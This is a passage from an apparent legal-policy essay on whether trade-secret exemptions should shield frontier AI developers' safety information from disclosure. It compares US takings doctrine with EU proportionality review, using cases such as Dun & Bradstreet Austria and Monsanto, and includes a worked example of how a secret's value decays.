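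This is a minority view. Morten quotes a 2020 GAO statement that federal law generally prohibits such disclosures, and he admits that most scholars have assumed the same. An official who relies on him risks prosecution if a court disagrees. The risk has probably grown since he wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Companies might also hand over less information if they expect the agency to publish it, at least where the agency can't compel them.

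Morten's proposal is more cautious than his legal claim. Agencies would share most secrets only with selected users, such as researchers, on terms that forbid competitive use. This resembles the restricted access discussed earlier, except that the agency would choose the readers.

For frontier AI, the larger problem is that the agencies have little to publish. The FTC made the most extensive federal request so far in October 2026, and Morten names it as the most notable regulator that Congress has barred from disclosing trade secrets. California receives summaries of developers' internal assessments, but state law exempts them from public records requests. Morten's argument would matter much more if Congress gave a new agency the power to collect safety records and said nothing about keeping them secret.

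### Weighing secrets in the European Union

In Europe, by contrast, the Trade Secrets Directive treats legally required disclosure as lawful, so a developer can't use the directive to defeat a rule that makes companies publish secrets in the public interest. The directive also doesn't stop authorities from releasing what companies have given them, where other law allows it, and it protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing if they acted to protect the general public interest.

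A developer can still rely on the rights to property and to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Courts then ask whether the restriction on those rights is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. An American court applying the takings test asks instead whether the government owes the company money. The European test suits safety information better because the judge must consider partial disclosure, but a company that loses a genuine secret is less likely to be compensated.

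The Court of Justice showed how the weighing works in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the February 2025 ruling on credit scoring that Margoni and King want to apply to training data. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had scored her, but Austrian law generally allowed the agency to refuse by claiming trade secrecy.

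The Court held that national law may not settle the conflict in advance, because the authority or court that sees the disputed information must weigh the competing interests case by case. It also said that a mathematical formula would not be enough, since she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. In this case, she needed different information from what a rival would want.

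The ruling requires someone other than the company to read what it has labelled a trade secret before a final decision is made, a step that the American state laws on frontier AI mostly lack. But the ruling interprets a right that individuals have over their own personal data, and someone worried that a model could help make a pathogen has no such right to invoke. Case-by-case weighing also takes time. The delay may not matter much for one customer's credit score, but a decision about a frontier model could come after its developer had replaced the model.

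### Do today's exemptions bind tomorrow's legislatures?

Legislatures often exempt trade secrets from disclosure to avoid lawsuits. LawAI calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim. Hattingh warns that developers will build their plans around the current rules, and that the rules will be harder to change as those expectations become better established.

The table of Monsanto's studies gives some support to his worry, since a promise made in 1972 was still costing the government twelve years later. But the table also shows the limits of that worry. The promise covered only data submitted while it lasted, Congress was free to change the terms for later data, and the remedy was compensation rather than continued secrecy.

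SB 53's exemption is also probably not a promise like the EPA's. The EPA held Monsanto's studies and promised to protect them, whereas California only lets developers leave passages out of a document and doesn't promise that the next law will too. Developers would reply that the cigarette companies won without any promise. The xAI case has not tested this point, because the judge went no further than whether xAI had identified a secret.

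Even if the expectation counts, delay can make it cheap to override. In the earlier model, an AI secret was worth $5 million in its first month and lost value with a catch-up time of four months. Its total value is then 5 × 4 = $20 million, but if the state announces the new rule a year ahead, what remains when the rule takes effect is only

20 × e^(−12/4) = $1 million.

The value of the chemical secret, which has a catch-up time of 72 months, falls only from $360 million to $305 million over the same year, so a year's notice helps much less. Some AI methods will keep their value longer than four months, and a state may not want to wait a year. But forced disclosure would not upset developers' expectations about secrets they create after the announcement, and in this industry those secrets soon become the important ones.

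A legislature can also limit how heavily companies can rely on a trade-secret exemption. Oregon requires drug companies to report on their prices and publishes the reports, but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's constitutional challenge to that law in 2025, though a request to suspend the ruling was pending in July 2026. xAI itself contrasted AB 2013 with laws that require a case-by-case judgment of the need for disclosure.

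Companies' expectations of confidentiality seem to become entrenched faster in politics than in law. No court blocked the EPA's 1994 plan to tighten the rules on confidentiality claims, but after industry opposed it, the old rules stayed in place for another 22 years.
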